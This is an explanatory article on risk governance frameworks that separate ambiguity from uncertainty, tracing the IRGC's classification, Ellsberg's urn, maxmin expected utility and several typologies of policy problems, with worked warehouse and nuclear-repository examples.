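# Risk governance frameworks that treat ambiguity as a separate class of risk

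## Risk as probability times damage, and where the formula fails

Risk governance consists of the rules, institutions and processes by which a society identifies, judges and handles risks. Companies, scientists, insurers and campaign groups take part alongside governments, often with no single authority above them. Since the 1970s, many risk analysts have defined risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Some risk governance frameworks start from the cases that this definition handles badly. Their designers hold that when people disagree about what a risk means, or about whether anyone should take it, a better estimate will not settle the matter, and the decision needs its own procedure.

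The best-known framework of this kind comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss foundation. It builds on work for the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU in German). The IRGC classifies risks as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous, and recommends a different way of making decisions for each.

### Hazard, risk and expected loss

A hazard is a potential for harm, while a risk is the harm it may do to particular people or things, together with how likely that harm is. Poison in a locked cabinet, for example, is a serious hazard but a very small risk. Renn (2008), in *White Paper on Risk Governance*, points out that a hazard may never do damage if nobody comes into contact with it, or if those who do are protected, for instance by immunisation.

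In 2023, two expert bodies reported together on the sweetener aspartame, one assessing hazard and the other risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", based on limited evidence about one type of liver cancer. A joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a 70 kg adult, that is 2,800 mg, or about 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day. IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) explains that the findings are compatible because the agency's categories rank the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all, not the probability of cancer at a given dose.

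The usual way to put a number on a risk is the expected loss. An analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each (p) by its damage (d), and adds up the results:

Expected loss = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Damage can be measured in deaths, money or any other unit, as long as the unit stays the same. Mathematicians have calculated probability-weighted averages since the 17th century, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the word "risk" acquired this meaning only with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants.

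An imaginary chemical warehouse has, in any year, a 1 in 10 chance of a leak costing €1 million, a 1 in 100 chance of a fire costing €20 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion costing €1 billion. In millions of euros, the expected loss is (0.1 × 1) + (0.01 × 20) + (0.0001 × 1,000), which is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1, or €400,000 a year. Sprinklers that halved the chance of a fire would save the owner €100,000 a year on average, so they are worth having if they cost less than that per year.

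The sum also omits how severe each outcome would be. The leak and the explosion each add €100,000 to the total, although the leak is a nuisance and the explosion would wreck a neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, which is 0.001 expected deaths, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, which is 0.0005. Anyone who goes strictly by expected deaths has to choose the second, and many people would not. Expected deaths also don't measure fairness. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death comes out better than exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each, because 0.9 is less than 1.

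Analysts have long had definitions of risk that keep the detail lost when probability is multiplied by damage. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a "set of triplets" that lists each scenario separately with its likelihood and consequence. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes. These definitions still require a list of scenarios, a probability for each, and some agreement about what counts as damage. Any of these may be missing.

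### Assessment, evaluation and management

*Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) divides work on a risk into assessment, evaluation and management. Assessment means estimating what could happen and how likely it is. Evaluation means judging whether people should accept the risk, and management means choosing measures and carrying them out. At the warehouse, engineers calculate the €400,000 figure, a licensing authority decides whether the town can tolerate that risk, and the owner installs the sprinklers.

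At the evaluation stage, the IRGC (2017) classifies a risk as acceptable if it needs no further reduction, tolerable if its benefits justify taking it once it has been reduced, and intolerable if no reduction would be enough. The IRGC also recommends that different people be responsible for studying a risk and for managing it, so that neither task distorts the other, but that both groups take part in the evaluation.

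In practice, assessment and management overlap. Managers sometimes have to act before any assessment exists, and assessors rely on conventions that are partly choices, such as which bodily changes count as adverse. Food toxicologists traditionally set the highest permitted human dose at one hundredth of the highest dose that did no observable harm to laboratory animals. The factor of one hundred reflects how much safety people want, but the resulting limit looks like a measurement. Renn concedes that evidence is never free of values but still defends the separation, because the two kinds of claim need different support. Claims about an option's probable consequences need data and models, while claims about whether those consequences are tolerable need arguments about what people want and owe each other. Much of the case for treating ambiguity separately depends on this distinction.

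### Three ways the formula fails

The formula is designed to handle uncertainty, so uncertainty alone does not make it fail. Analysts distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge and which research can reduce, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains after any amount of research. A player who suspects a die is loaded can roll it a thousand times to find out. The next roll of a fair die stays unpredictable, but its probabilities are practically certain, which is enough to apply the formula.

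Real cases are rarely so tidy, and the classification itself is open to dispute. Renn classes ignorance, and the errors that come from leaving things out of a model, as aleatory, meaning that science can describe them but not resolve them. This is odd, since later research often removes ignorance. The classification matters in practice because a regulator who believes that more research cannot help has little reason to wait for it.

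The formula is unreliable, first, when nobody can trace the causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but this is correct only if the valves fail independently. A single fire or maintenance mistake can disable all three, so the real chance can be much higher. Large electricity grids contain many such dependencies. The natural response is better modelling, which is often sufficient.

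Sometimes the causes of a risk are clear enough but the probabilities are unknown. If the warehouse takes in a new chemical with no accident record, specialists might put the yearly chance of an explosion anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The expected loss then lies between €400,000 and €10.3 million, and the arithmetic gives the owner no reason to prefer either end. Almost every practical decision has this problem to some degree, since only idealised dice and coins have probabilities that are known for certain. Treating a probability as known is a simplification, which is reasonable for a machine part with a long service history but much less so for a new type of part. Decision theorists often call the condition of unknown probabilities "ambiguity". The full name, decision-theoretic ambiguity, distinguishes it from the IRGC's use of the word.

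The formula fails in a third way when people accept the same findings but disagree about what they mean, which is ambiguity in the IRGC's sense. Renn gives the example of an experiment in which electromagnetic radiation intensifies the activity of nerve cells in the brain. One reader may see an adverse effect and another a bodily response with no bearing on health, and measuring the activity more exactly would not settle the disagreement. People may also agree that something is harmful, as with passive smoking, but disagree about whether to tolerate it. The warehouse owner and the neighbours might both accept the €400,000 figure and still disagree about whether the risk is tolerable, because the owner takes the profit while the neighbours live with the danger of an explosion.

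The IRGC's four knowledge classes follow from these difficulties. A simple risk has an obvious cause and an uncontroversial remedy, as with car accidents and seat belts. A complex risk has many interacting causes that are hard to trace and quantify. An uncertain risk cannot be estimated reliably from the data, even after analysis. An ambiguous risk is one on which people can legitimately disagree, either about what the evidence means or about whether the risk is tolerable.

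The labels describe the state of knowledge about a risk, not its size, so a small risk can be ambiguous and a very large one simple. According to the IRGC, most risks combine several of the characteristics, and the mix can change over time, so a label is at best a judgement about which characteristic predominates at the moment. Someone has to make that judgement, quite possibly while experts still disagree.

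### Precaution

When evidence is thin, the best-known alternative to calculating risk is precaution, which means acting to limit a possible serious harm, and keeping decisions reversible, before anyone has established that the harm is real. In 1992, governments wrote a precautionary principle into the United Nations' Rio Declaration and into the treaty that now governs the working of the European Union. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle applies where there are scientific grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment but no conclusive proof. In such cases, authorities may, and often should, take protective measures.

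The reasoning depends on the difference between two kinds of error. A false positive is a finding of danger where there is none, and a false negative is a danger that investigators miss. Scientists guard mainly against false positives, and with good reason, since textbooks would otherwise fill with unproven effects. An airline that suspects an engine defect has the opposite priority, because delaying a flight for a sound engine does far less harm than taking off with a defective one. Since the two decisions have different consequences, there is no reason to require the same amount of evidence for both. A regulator can act on a suspicion that a scientific journal would rightly decline to publish as a finding.

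Precaution in this sense is a legal principle for dangers whose existence is still in doubt. It differs from a general dislike of risk, which leads a cautious gambler to avoid the worst outcomes even when the exact odds are known. Precaution can also do harm, because a ban on a harmless product deprives people of its benefits. For this reason, the IRGC advised regulators against prohibiting every development that involves uncertainty in synthetic biology, the design of biological systems that do not occur in nature.

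Precaution is a response to missing evidence, but the warehouse owner and the neighbours have all the evidence they need. A rule about how much proof to require cannot settle whose view of the explosion should prevail.

### The two advisory bodies

Germany's federal ministries for research and the environment set up the WBGU in 1992. The council mainly serves the federal government, but its mandate also includes informing the public. Under its *Joint Decree (October 25, 2000)*, it has up to nine members and reports every two years. Members may not belong to the government or represent a business association or trade union, and a dissenting minority can have its opinion printed in the report. The WBGU's *World in Transition* (1998) divided global environmental dangers into classes and then assigned methods of assessment and management to each class.

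The IRGC did not answer to any single government. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), several of whom had helped to run it, recount in *The International Risk Governance Council* that it began in Geneva in 2003 with the help of the Swiss government. Its early money came from Swiss public agencies and from companies such as the reinsurer Swiss Re and the electricity producer EDF. It moved to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, in 2012 and closed in 2023. It addressed its advice to policymakers, regulators and risk managers in any country, none of whom had to follow it.

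Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, helped shape both bodies' schemes. He sat on the WBGU and, with Andreas Klinke, was mainly responsible for its classification. By 1999 Klinke and Renn were already proposing a separate "ambiguity management" for conflicts among experts and between experts and social groups. Renn then led the work on the IRGC's framework, which first appeared in 2005. The German and Swiss schemes are therefore similar because one idea developed across both, and their similarity should not count as independent confirmation by two groups of experts.

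### When disagreement should change the procedure

An analyst could include disagreement in the calculation by averaging the specialists' estimates for the new chemical, which would put the expected loss at about €5.4 million a year, and by putting a monetary value on the neighbours' objections. This may be quite sensible for a choice that one person makes with their own money. It is less convincing where several parties have to live with the result, since each can reject the weights the analyst gave to the others. But a separate procedure for handling disagreement also has drawbacks, because it takes time and can reward those who gain from prolonging the dispute. The IRGC itself lists indecision among the failures of risk governance and warns that involving too many parties may lead to inertia.

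The dispute over catastrophic risk from frontier AI is the hardest current test of when disagreement should change the procedure for deciding, and not only the number fed into it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Experts disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen, how probable it is and whether the benefits justify the risk, and the models keep changing while they argue.

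## How decision theorists came to use the word ambiguity, 1921 to 1989

Economists were using "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities decades before the IRGC used it for disputes about what a risk means. They developed rules for choosing when the odds are unknown. These rules can handle some disagreements among experts, but not disagreements about what people should tolerate.

### Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty

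The American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why firms make profits, since perfect competition should push prices down to costs. Ordinary chance could not be the reason, because a bakery that knows one loaf in fifty will burn can add the cost of the waste to the price of the rest. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) traced profit to the cases where nobody can work out the odds. He called these unmeasurable cases "uncertainty" and kept "risk" for the measurable ones.

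Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the shape of the die. An insurer can count past fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few comparable cases, and has to rely on an estimate. Knight admitted that the last two differ only by degree, since no situation is completely unlike all others. This is a problem for any scheme that sorts risks into classes by what people know about them.

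Frank Knight noticed that a manufacturer considering a venture judges both how it will turn out and how far to trust that opinion, and that both judgements affect the decision. Yet he thought that a person who knew only that an urn held red and black balls, and had to bet on which colour would be drawn, would have to treat the two colours as equally likely.

By the 1950s, some theorists doubted that unmeasurable uncertainty existed. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1926 that a person's bets reveal their degrees of belief. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage set out axioms, or rules of consistent choice, and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as though every event had a probability and as though they were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is calculated like expected loss, but with how much the person values each outcome in place of the damage. If reasonable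 people obey the axioms, an observer can work out their probabilities even for Knight's unique cases.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described choices that break Savage's axioms. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The player first chooses between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

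| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | b |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1 − b |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Here b is the player's probability for black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Yellow then has probability 2/3 − b, so "red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b.

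Most people Ellsberg asked preferred a bet on red to one on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If they were maximising expected utility, the first choice would mean that 1/3 > b, where b is the probability they gave to black. The second would mean that 2/3 > 1 − b, and therefore that b > 1/3, which contradicts the first. A dislike of gambling cannot explain the pattern either, because all four bets have the same two prizes and differ only in the chance of winning.

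The choices also break the axiom that Savage called the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options pay the same when an event occurs, that event should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the first two bets and $100 on either of the last two, so the player should ignore it in both choices. Both choices are then between red and black, but players typically choose red in the first and black in the second.

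Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting the question to colleagues and others without a controlled experiment, though he cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman that supported him. Some people, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. More tellingly, many who broke them stood by their choices after thinking it over, including Savage himself. Another version used two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mix. Most people preferred to draw from the known urn whichever colour they were betting on, and many still did when the known urn's odds were slightly worse, at 49 to 51. Knight had expected people to treat the unknown urn as an even chance.

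### What Ellsberg meant by ambiguity

Ellsberg attributed the pattern to the player's information about the odds. He described the ambiguity of that information as "a quality depending on the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information" that determines how confident a person feels in an estimate of the odds. Because unanimity matters, someone with a great deal of evidence can still face high ambiguity if the evidence or the experts conflict. Decision-theoretic ambiguity therefore included expert disagreement from the beginning, but only disagreement about how likely things are.

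In *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* (2014), the Norwegian safety researchers Johansen and Rausand objected that definitions of this kind are hard to tell apart from plain uncertainty. They added that "unknown probability" means little to anyone who regards a probability as a personal judgement, because on that view there is no true probability to know. The urn example largely answers this second objection. A player can hold a personal best estimate of one third for black and still prefer to bet on red, because the estimate for red is based on a count of the balls, while the estimate for black is based on very little.

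Ellsberg also proposed a rule that reproduces these choices. The player calculates each bet's expected value twice, once under a best estimate of the odds and once under the worst odds that still seem reasonable, then averages the two, with more weight on the best estimate the more they trust it. If the best estimate for black is 1/3 and has a weight of one quarter, the bet on black is worth about $8 and the bet on red $33. "Red or yellow" is worth about $42 and "black or yellow" $67. If a small sample from the urn raised the weight to three quarters, black would rise to $25 and "red or yellow" to $58. The preference for known odds would therefore weaken as the player learned more about the urn.

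Ellsberg pointed out that the rule tends to favour whatever people are already doing, because the odds of a familiar activity usually look better known than those of an innovation. The effect can resemble precaution, but the rule may also lead people to continue a familiar practice that is quite dangerous.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the idea a general mathematical form. A prior is a probability distribution that a person holds before new evidence arrives. The two theorists, then at Tel Aviv University, let the decision-maker hold a whole set of priors, written C. The value of an option f is its expected utility under whichever prior in the set is worst for it:

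V(f) = min over p in C of [p₁u(f₁) + p₂u(f₂) + … + pₙu(fₙ)]

Here f₁ to fₙ are the option's results in each possible state of the world, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of those states, and u is the utility of each result. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest V. The rule is called "maxmin" because each V is a minimum and the decision-maker chooses the largest.

Two experts can supply the set. Suppose a fault nobody has seen before appears in a new type of cooling plant. It lies in either a seal or a sensor, and replacing only the wrong one causes a leak costing €10 million. Replacing one part costs €1 million. Replacing both means closing the plant, at a total cost of €6 million. A mechanical engineer puts the chance that the fault is in the seal at 80%, and an electrical engineer puts it at 30%. The table gives expected costs in millions of euros, with utility equal to the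 negative of cost.

| Option | Mechanical engineer's odds | Electrical engineer's odds | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the seal | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 | 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Replace the sensor | 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 | 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Replace both | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under maxmin, the owner replaces both parts, although neither engineer would recommend it. An owner who averaged the two opinions would replace only the seal. The set C also contains every weighted average of the two opinions, but one of the original two always gives the worst expected cost, so checking those two opinions is enough.

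In the final version, published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people who satisfy certain axioms choose as if they were using this formula. Under one axiom, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a bet on black or a bet on yellow might have no chance of winning. A player can hedge by tossing a fair coin to decide between them, which gives a one-third probability of winning however many of the 60 balls are black. Another axiom is weaker than the usual requirement in expected utility theory. It allows the player to value a hedge, but mixing both options with the same sure result must not change how the player ranks them.

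The proof derives the set of priors from a person's choices, so it doesn't help the owner decide whose opinions to include. If the owner dismisses the electrical engineer as unqualified, the best course is to replace only the seal. Anyone who applies maxmin to a public risk must first decide who counts as an expert.

### Choices made in sequence

Ambiguity aversion can lead to inconsistent choices when one decision follows another. Suppose a player holds the "red or yellow" bet in Ellsberg's urn and follows maxmin, allowing for any number of black balls from 0 to 60. At worst her bet is worth $33, while "black or yellow" is worth $67 for certain, so she pays $10 to swap. Someone then draws the ball and tells her only that it is not yellow. Her new bet now wins on black and her old one on red. If she updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule, red has a chance of at least one third but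 black may have none, so she pays another $10 to swap back.

She ends up with her original bet and $20 less. If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have paid and she would have wasted $10. Whatever the colour, she would have done better to keep her first bet. Ellsberg had denied that his cautious decision-makers were throwing away utility. He was right about a single choice, but a player who decides one step at a time can still throw utility away.

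Part of the reply is that she could revise her beliefs differently. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1991) sets out several rules for doing so. Under a maximum likelihood rule, she keeps only the priors that made the news most probable. "Not yellow" was most probable if all 60 uncertain balls were black, so black now has a two in three chance and she keeps her new bet. But at the start she also preferred a simple bet on red to one on black, and after the same news she would want to switch that bet to black. Once yellow is ruled out, both pairs of bets become a choice between red and black, so preferring either colour reverses one of her earlier choices.

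A better defence is to plan ahead. If she foresees that she will want to swap back, she can refuse the first swap, or make it and commit to keeping the new bet. Either course avoids the sure loss, but refusing means giving up a bet she prefers, and committing means ignoring her later wishes. Keeping such a commitment may be hard for a regulator that reviews a licence after every new study, perhaps under a different government each time. The objection is therefore stronger against maxmin as a standing policy than against a preference for known odds in a single decision.

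### Two meanings of one word

Renn acknowledged in the IRGC's white paper that "ambiguity" could mislead, because the word has other connotations in everyday English. He also noted that some analysts use it for an inability to estimate probabilities. Renn used it for disputes over the meaning or tolerability of a risk, as the policy scholar Andy Stirling did in his own grid. A risk can be ambiguous in either sense, both or neither.

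| | People agree how bad or tolerable it is | People dispute how bad or tolerable it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Odds known** | Car accidents and seat belts: neither sense | Bicycle helmets: governance sense |
| **Odds unknown** | A novel fault in a cooling plant: decision-theoretic sense | Climate change: both senses |

Renn uses the example of bicycle helmets. He regards the statistics as straightforward, yet some countries let cyclists choose whether to wear one, while others are more paternalistic. By contrast, the engineers disagree about the odds of a leak at the faulty cooling plant, but everyone accepts that a leak would be bad and would cost €10 million.

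Maxmin works for the cooling plant because the formula allows many probabilities but only one utility function. In the helmet case, the probabilities are settled and the utilities are in dispute. Suppose everyone accepts that a helmet law would prevent 50 serious head injuries a year in a country with a million cyclists. A surgeon who counts only injuries scores the law at +50. A civil libertarian thinks that forcing one person to wear a helmet is as bad as one ten-thousandth of a serious injury. Over a million cyclists, that equals 100 serious injuries, so the libertarian scores the law at −50. The set of priors has only one member, so taking the minimum over it changes nothing, and whether the law is favored still depends on whose utilities are used.

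Extending the rule to take the worst score across people as well would make its answer depend on the starting point. If having no law counts as zero, the law's worst score is −50, and the legislature should reject it. But if the law already exists and counts as zero, repeal scores −50 for the surgeon, and the legislature should keep the law. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof gives no reason to prefer either starting point, since it leaves the zero and the unit of the utility scale open. It also gives no way to compare one person's units with another's, so someone has to decide how much the surgeon's injuries count against the libertarian's freedom.

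## Sorting policy problems by agreement on facts and values, 1959 to 2003

Decision theorists had no rule for weighing the injuries that concerned the surgeon against the freedom that concerned the libertarian. Sociologists and political scientists instead sorted such conflicts by what people agreed and disagreed about, and proposed a different procedure for each type.

An imaginary nuclear waste repository makes their answers easier to compare. A government wants to bury the country's spent fuel in clay 500 metres beneath a small town. The fuel will stay dangerous for more than 100,000 years. Geologists disagree about how fast groundwater could carry radioactive material to the surface. The town and the government disagree about whether one place should take the waste from electricity the whole country uses, and whether later generations should be able to dig it up.

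### Knowledge on one axis, values on the other

Thompson and Tuden's *Strategies, Structures, and Processes of Organizational Decision* (1959) sorted an organisation's decisions by whether its members agree about causes and whether they prefer the same outcomes. Douglas and Wildavsky's *Risk and Culture* (1982) sorted public dangers by how certain the knowledge is and whether people consent to the risk. Hisschemöller and Hoppe's *Coping with intractable controversies* (1995) sorted policy problems by how certain the knowledge is and whether people agree on values.

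| | Little dispute | Only the facts in dispute | Only the values in dispute | Both in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thompson and Tuden** | Computation | Majority judgement | Compromise | Inspiration |
| **Douglas and Wildavsky** | Calculation | Research | Coercion or discussion | "?" |
| **Hisschemöller and Hoppe** | Rules | Negotiation | Accommodation | Learning |

Thompson and Tuden matched each cell to a kind of organisation. If members agree on both causes and desired outcomes, a bureaucracy can work out the answer. If they want the same outcome but dispute the causes, competent colleagues should each have an equal vote. If they agree about causes but want different outcomes, representatives of each side should bargain. If they agree on neither, Thompson and Tuden could suggest only inspiration, typically from a leader whose vision restores some common purpose.

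The repository belongs in that last cell if the town takes part in the decision. If the waste agency decides alone, its engineers may all want deep burial at a reasonable cost and disagree only about groundwater, in which case they can vote. The typology covers disagreement among an organisation's members, so a problem's place in it depends on who is a member.

Douglas and Wildavsky included the wider public by making consent one of their axes. They thought most of the dangers Americans were arguing about combined uncertain knowledge with contested consent, and they printed a question mark in that cell in place of a solution. They argued that such disputes last because campaign groups select dangers that help hold the group together, and pollution by a corrupt outside world does this well. If so, better groundwater data might do little to end a campaign against the repository.

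The philosopher Ian Hacking, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, objected that it played down objective facts. He cited a 1978 British government report on a gas-processing site on an island in the Thames, which estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident killing more than 1,500 people. That is at least 1.5 expected deaths a year, and Hacking doubted that anyone needed sociology to explain the fear. Cultural theorists can partly answer this objection. According to *Cultural Theory and Risk*, they accept technical work on identifying hazards and object only when experts treat risk as though trust, liability and consent had no part in it.

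Hisschemöller and Hoppe put learning in the empty cell. They called a problem "structured" when people largely agree on both knowledge and values, "moderately structured" when they largely agree on only one, and "unstructured" when they agree on neither. Officials can apply rules to a structured problem. When only the knowledge is in doubt, the parties negotiate over the means, and when only the values conflict, they look for an accommodation each side can accept. For an unstructured problem, people with opposing views must work out what the problem is before anyone chooses a solution.

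In *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design*, Hoppe (2018) broke this work into steps. The designer asks why the situation is a mess, what separates it from a better one, which of those gaps anyone could bridge, and finally where there is a real opportunity to improve matters or reduce suffering. At the repository, a designer asking the first question might find that much of the opposition concerns the future of nuclear power, since a disposal site makes it easier to keep producing waste. Hoppe advises spending a third to a half of analysis and design time on finding the right problem.

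Hoppe himself sees a weakness in the method, because each new question pushes the previous one into the background. A minister who wants the repository built could follow every step and still drop nuclear power from the discussion early. Hoppe accepts that policy design always mixes reasoning with a struggle for power, so learning cannot be a neutral alternative to politics.

### Post-normal science

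Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, changed the axes. One axis is "systems uncertainties", meaning how hard it is to understand or manage the whole system. The other is "decision stakes", meaning all the costs, benefits and value commitments involved. Both run from low to high, and the diagram has three zones instead of four cells.

When uncertainty and decision stakes are both low, Funtowicz and Ravetz recommend applied science, in which researchers use standard techniques and the users of the results help to check them. When either is moderate, they recommend professional consultancy, in which a client relies on the judgement of an expert such as a surgeon or senior engineer. Experts' judgements can differ, so two competent safety engineers may reach different conclusions about the same plant. When either is high, they recommend post-normal science, a name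 that refers to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", the routine solving of puzzles within an accepted theory. In a typical post-normal problem, they write, "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent".

Their remedy is an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a stake in the issue helps judge the quality of the scientific evidence. This gives lay people a larger role than consent does, because they can question the data as well as the decision. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite Lyme disease, where local residents first noticed a pattern in vague symptoms that doctors later traced to a tick-borne infection. Residents near the repository might know of old wells that are missing from the geologists' maps. Such knowledge is more likely to help assess the local water than predict how clay will behave over 100,000 years.

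The word "either" makes the post-normal zone very large. Funtowicz and Ravetz place every major technological hazard in it, so the repository would stay there even if the geologists settled their dispute, whereas Thompson and Tuden would move it from inspiration to compromise. The stakes axis also combines two things, since Funtowicz and Ravetz describe its upper end both as high stakes and as conflicting purposes. If the town welcomed the repository and the geologists agreed, the stakes would still be high but no purposes would conflict. It is unclear what an extended peer community would then add beyond another check on the evidence.

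Funtowicz and Ravetz also asked whether campaigners who dismiss all contrary evidence are legitimate members of the extended peer community. They gave no test for deciding this, only the hope that a shared commitment to integrity would maintain standards, as it does among scientists. Ravetz (2007) later wrote that the theory was "approaching obsolescence" and needed renewal. He added that establishing the community's legitimacy required a fresh look at how science is used in policy.

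### Stirling's four conditions

From the late 1990s, Andy Stirling developed a grid whose axes both concern knowledge. One is how well people can establish the probabilities, and the other is how well they can define the possible outcomes.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined or contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

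Stirling's "uncertainty" is close to what Ellsberg called ambiguity. Stirling uses "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities are firm but people cannot agree how to describe the outcomes. This is easiest to picture when an event is certain. If the government builds the repository, guards and monitoring equipment are certain to surround the town for decades. Some residents may find this reassuring, while others may think it ruins the town.

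Stirling can put different parts of the repository problem in different cells. The early corrosion of the steel containers may count as risk, because engineers have long experience with steel. Groundwater flow over 100,000 years falls under uncertainty, and the question of what the town would gain or lose falls under ambiguity. Ignorance covers whatever nobody has thought of, such as a future use of deep clay that would lead people to drill into the waste.

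Stirling matches each condition to its own methods. For risk, he accepts conventional assessment. For uncertainty, he recommends separate optimistic and pessimistic scenarios and explicit rules such as maxmin. For ambiguity, he suggests methods that show how the answer changes with the way people frame the question, and for ignorance, options that are reversible, flexible and diverse. This advice can conflict when one project involves several conditions. For example, a repository that stays open lets a later generation correct a mistake, but it also depends on that generation to guard it.

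The repository's fairness problem fits less easily into Stirling's grid, where the town's refusal counts only if someone treats unfairness as one of the outcomes or as part of the framing. Douglas and Wildavsky would record the refusal directly, as missing consent.

### Plural and conditional advice

In a 2010 *Nature* article, Stirling argued that scientific advisers should stop reducing disagreement to a single conclusion. He wanted their advice to be plural, setting out several reasonable interpretations, and conditional, stating the assumptions and values each depends on. He pointed to 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Together, they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

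One of his methods, multicriteria mapping, asks each adviser to score the options on several criteria and to weight the criteria by importance. Suppose advisers compare a sealed repository with one that stays open for retrieval. They agree to score the sealed one 90 out of 100 for safety without guards and 20 for the ability to correct mistakes, and the open one 50 and 90. With w as the weight on safety, between 0 and 1, the totals are:

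Sealed: 90w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 70w

Open: 50w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 40w

The sealed repository scores higher when 110w is greater than 70, or when w is above about 0.64. An adviser who gives safety 70% of the weight will recommend sealing, by 69 points to 62, while one who weights the criteria equally will recommend keeping it open, by 70 to 55. A committee told to reach a consensus might report either recommendation as the scientific answer. Advisers giving plural and conditional advice would report the threshold of 0.64 and leave the weighting to people who are accountable for it.

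Stirling also appealed to logic, citing work in rational choice theory that won a Nobel prize. The difficulty can arise when three groups rank three options for storing waste. The geologists prefer a sealed repository, then an open one, then leaving the waste in stores at the power stations. The town prefers the power stations, then a sealed repository, then an open one. Environmental campaigners prefer an open repository, then the power stations, then a sealed one. Two of the three groups prefer sealed to open, two prefer open to the power stations, and two prefer the power stations to sealed, so every option loses to another by a majority.

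Stirling concluded from this that definitive science-based decisions are a contradiction in terms when ambiguity prevails. That goes too far, because the result shows only that nobody can guarantee a single answer, and one may still exist. If the campaigners had ranked the sealed repository first, it would have beaten both alternatives, however much the groups disagreed about the reasons.

His evidence that plural advice works in practice is encouraging but limited. In 1999 he used multicriteria mapping to study leading scientific advisers' views on genetically modified crops, in work funded by the food company Unilever. Civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use" to policymakers, but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. He also praised the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose members explain their differences publicly and still set an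 interest rate. But the government gives that committee an inflation target, so its members argue mainly about causes and can settle their disagreements by a vote. The committee is a good example of Thompson and Tuden's majority judgement, but a weaker guide to a dispute over whether one town should take everyone's waste.

### Whether facts and values can be separated

All these typologies except Stirling's put something like facts on one axis and something like values on the other. Critics object that facts and values are too entangled to separate this way. Jasanoff's *The Songlines of Risk* describes a positivist view, dominant in government and science, that treats risk as a tangible product of real processes. On that view, analysts can establish how certain the facts are before anyone discusses values.

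The repository is hard to classify because agreement on the facts depends on the period the regulator chooses. The geologists might agree that almost nothing will leak over 1,000 years but disagree sharply about 100,000 years. The regulator's choice depends partly on how much it thinks people today owe distant generations. Changing the cut-off date would move the project to another cell without any new evidence about the clay.

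Stirling's grid has a related problem. Johansen and Rausand point out that treating ambiguity as a special condition implies that risk has a single objective description in other conditions, which many risk researchers deny. Stirling had already conceded part of this. He considers risk methods suitable for road safety statistics and familiar diseases, but warns that even in these cases, unforeseen possibilities and too much aggregation can undermine the probabilities.

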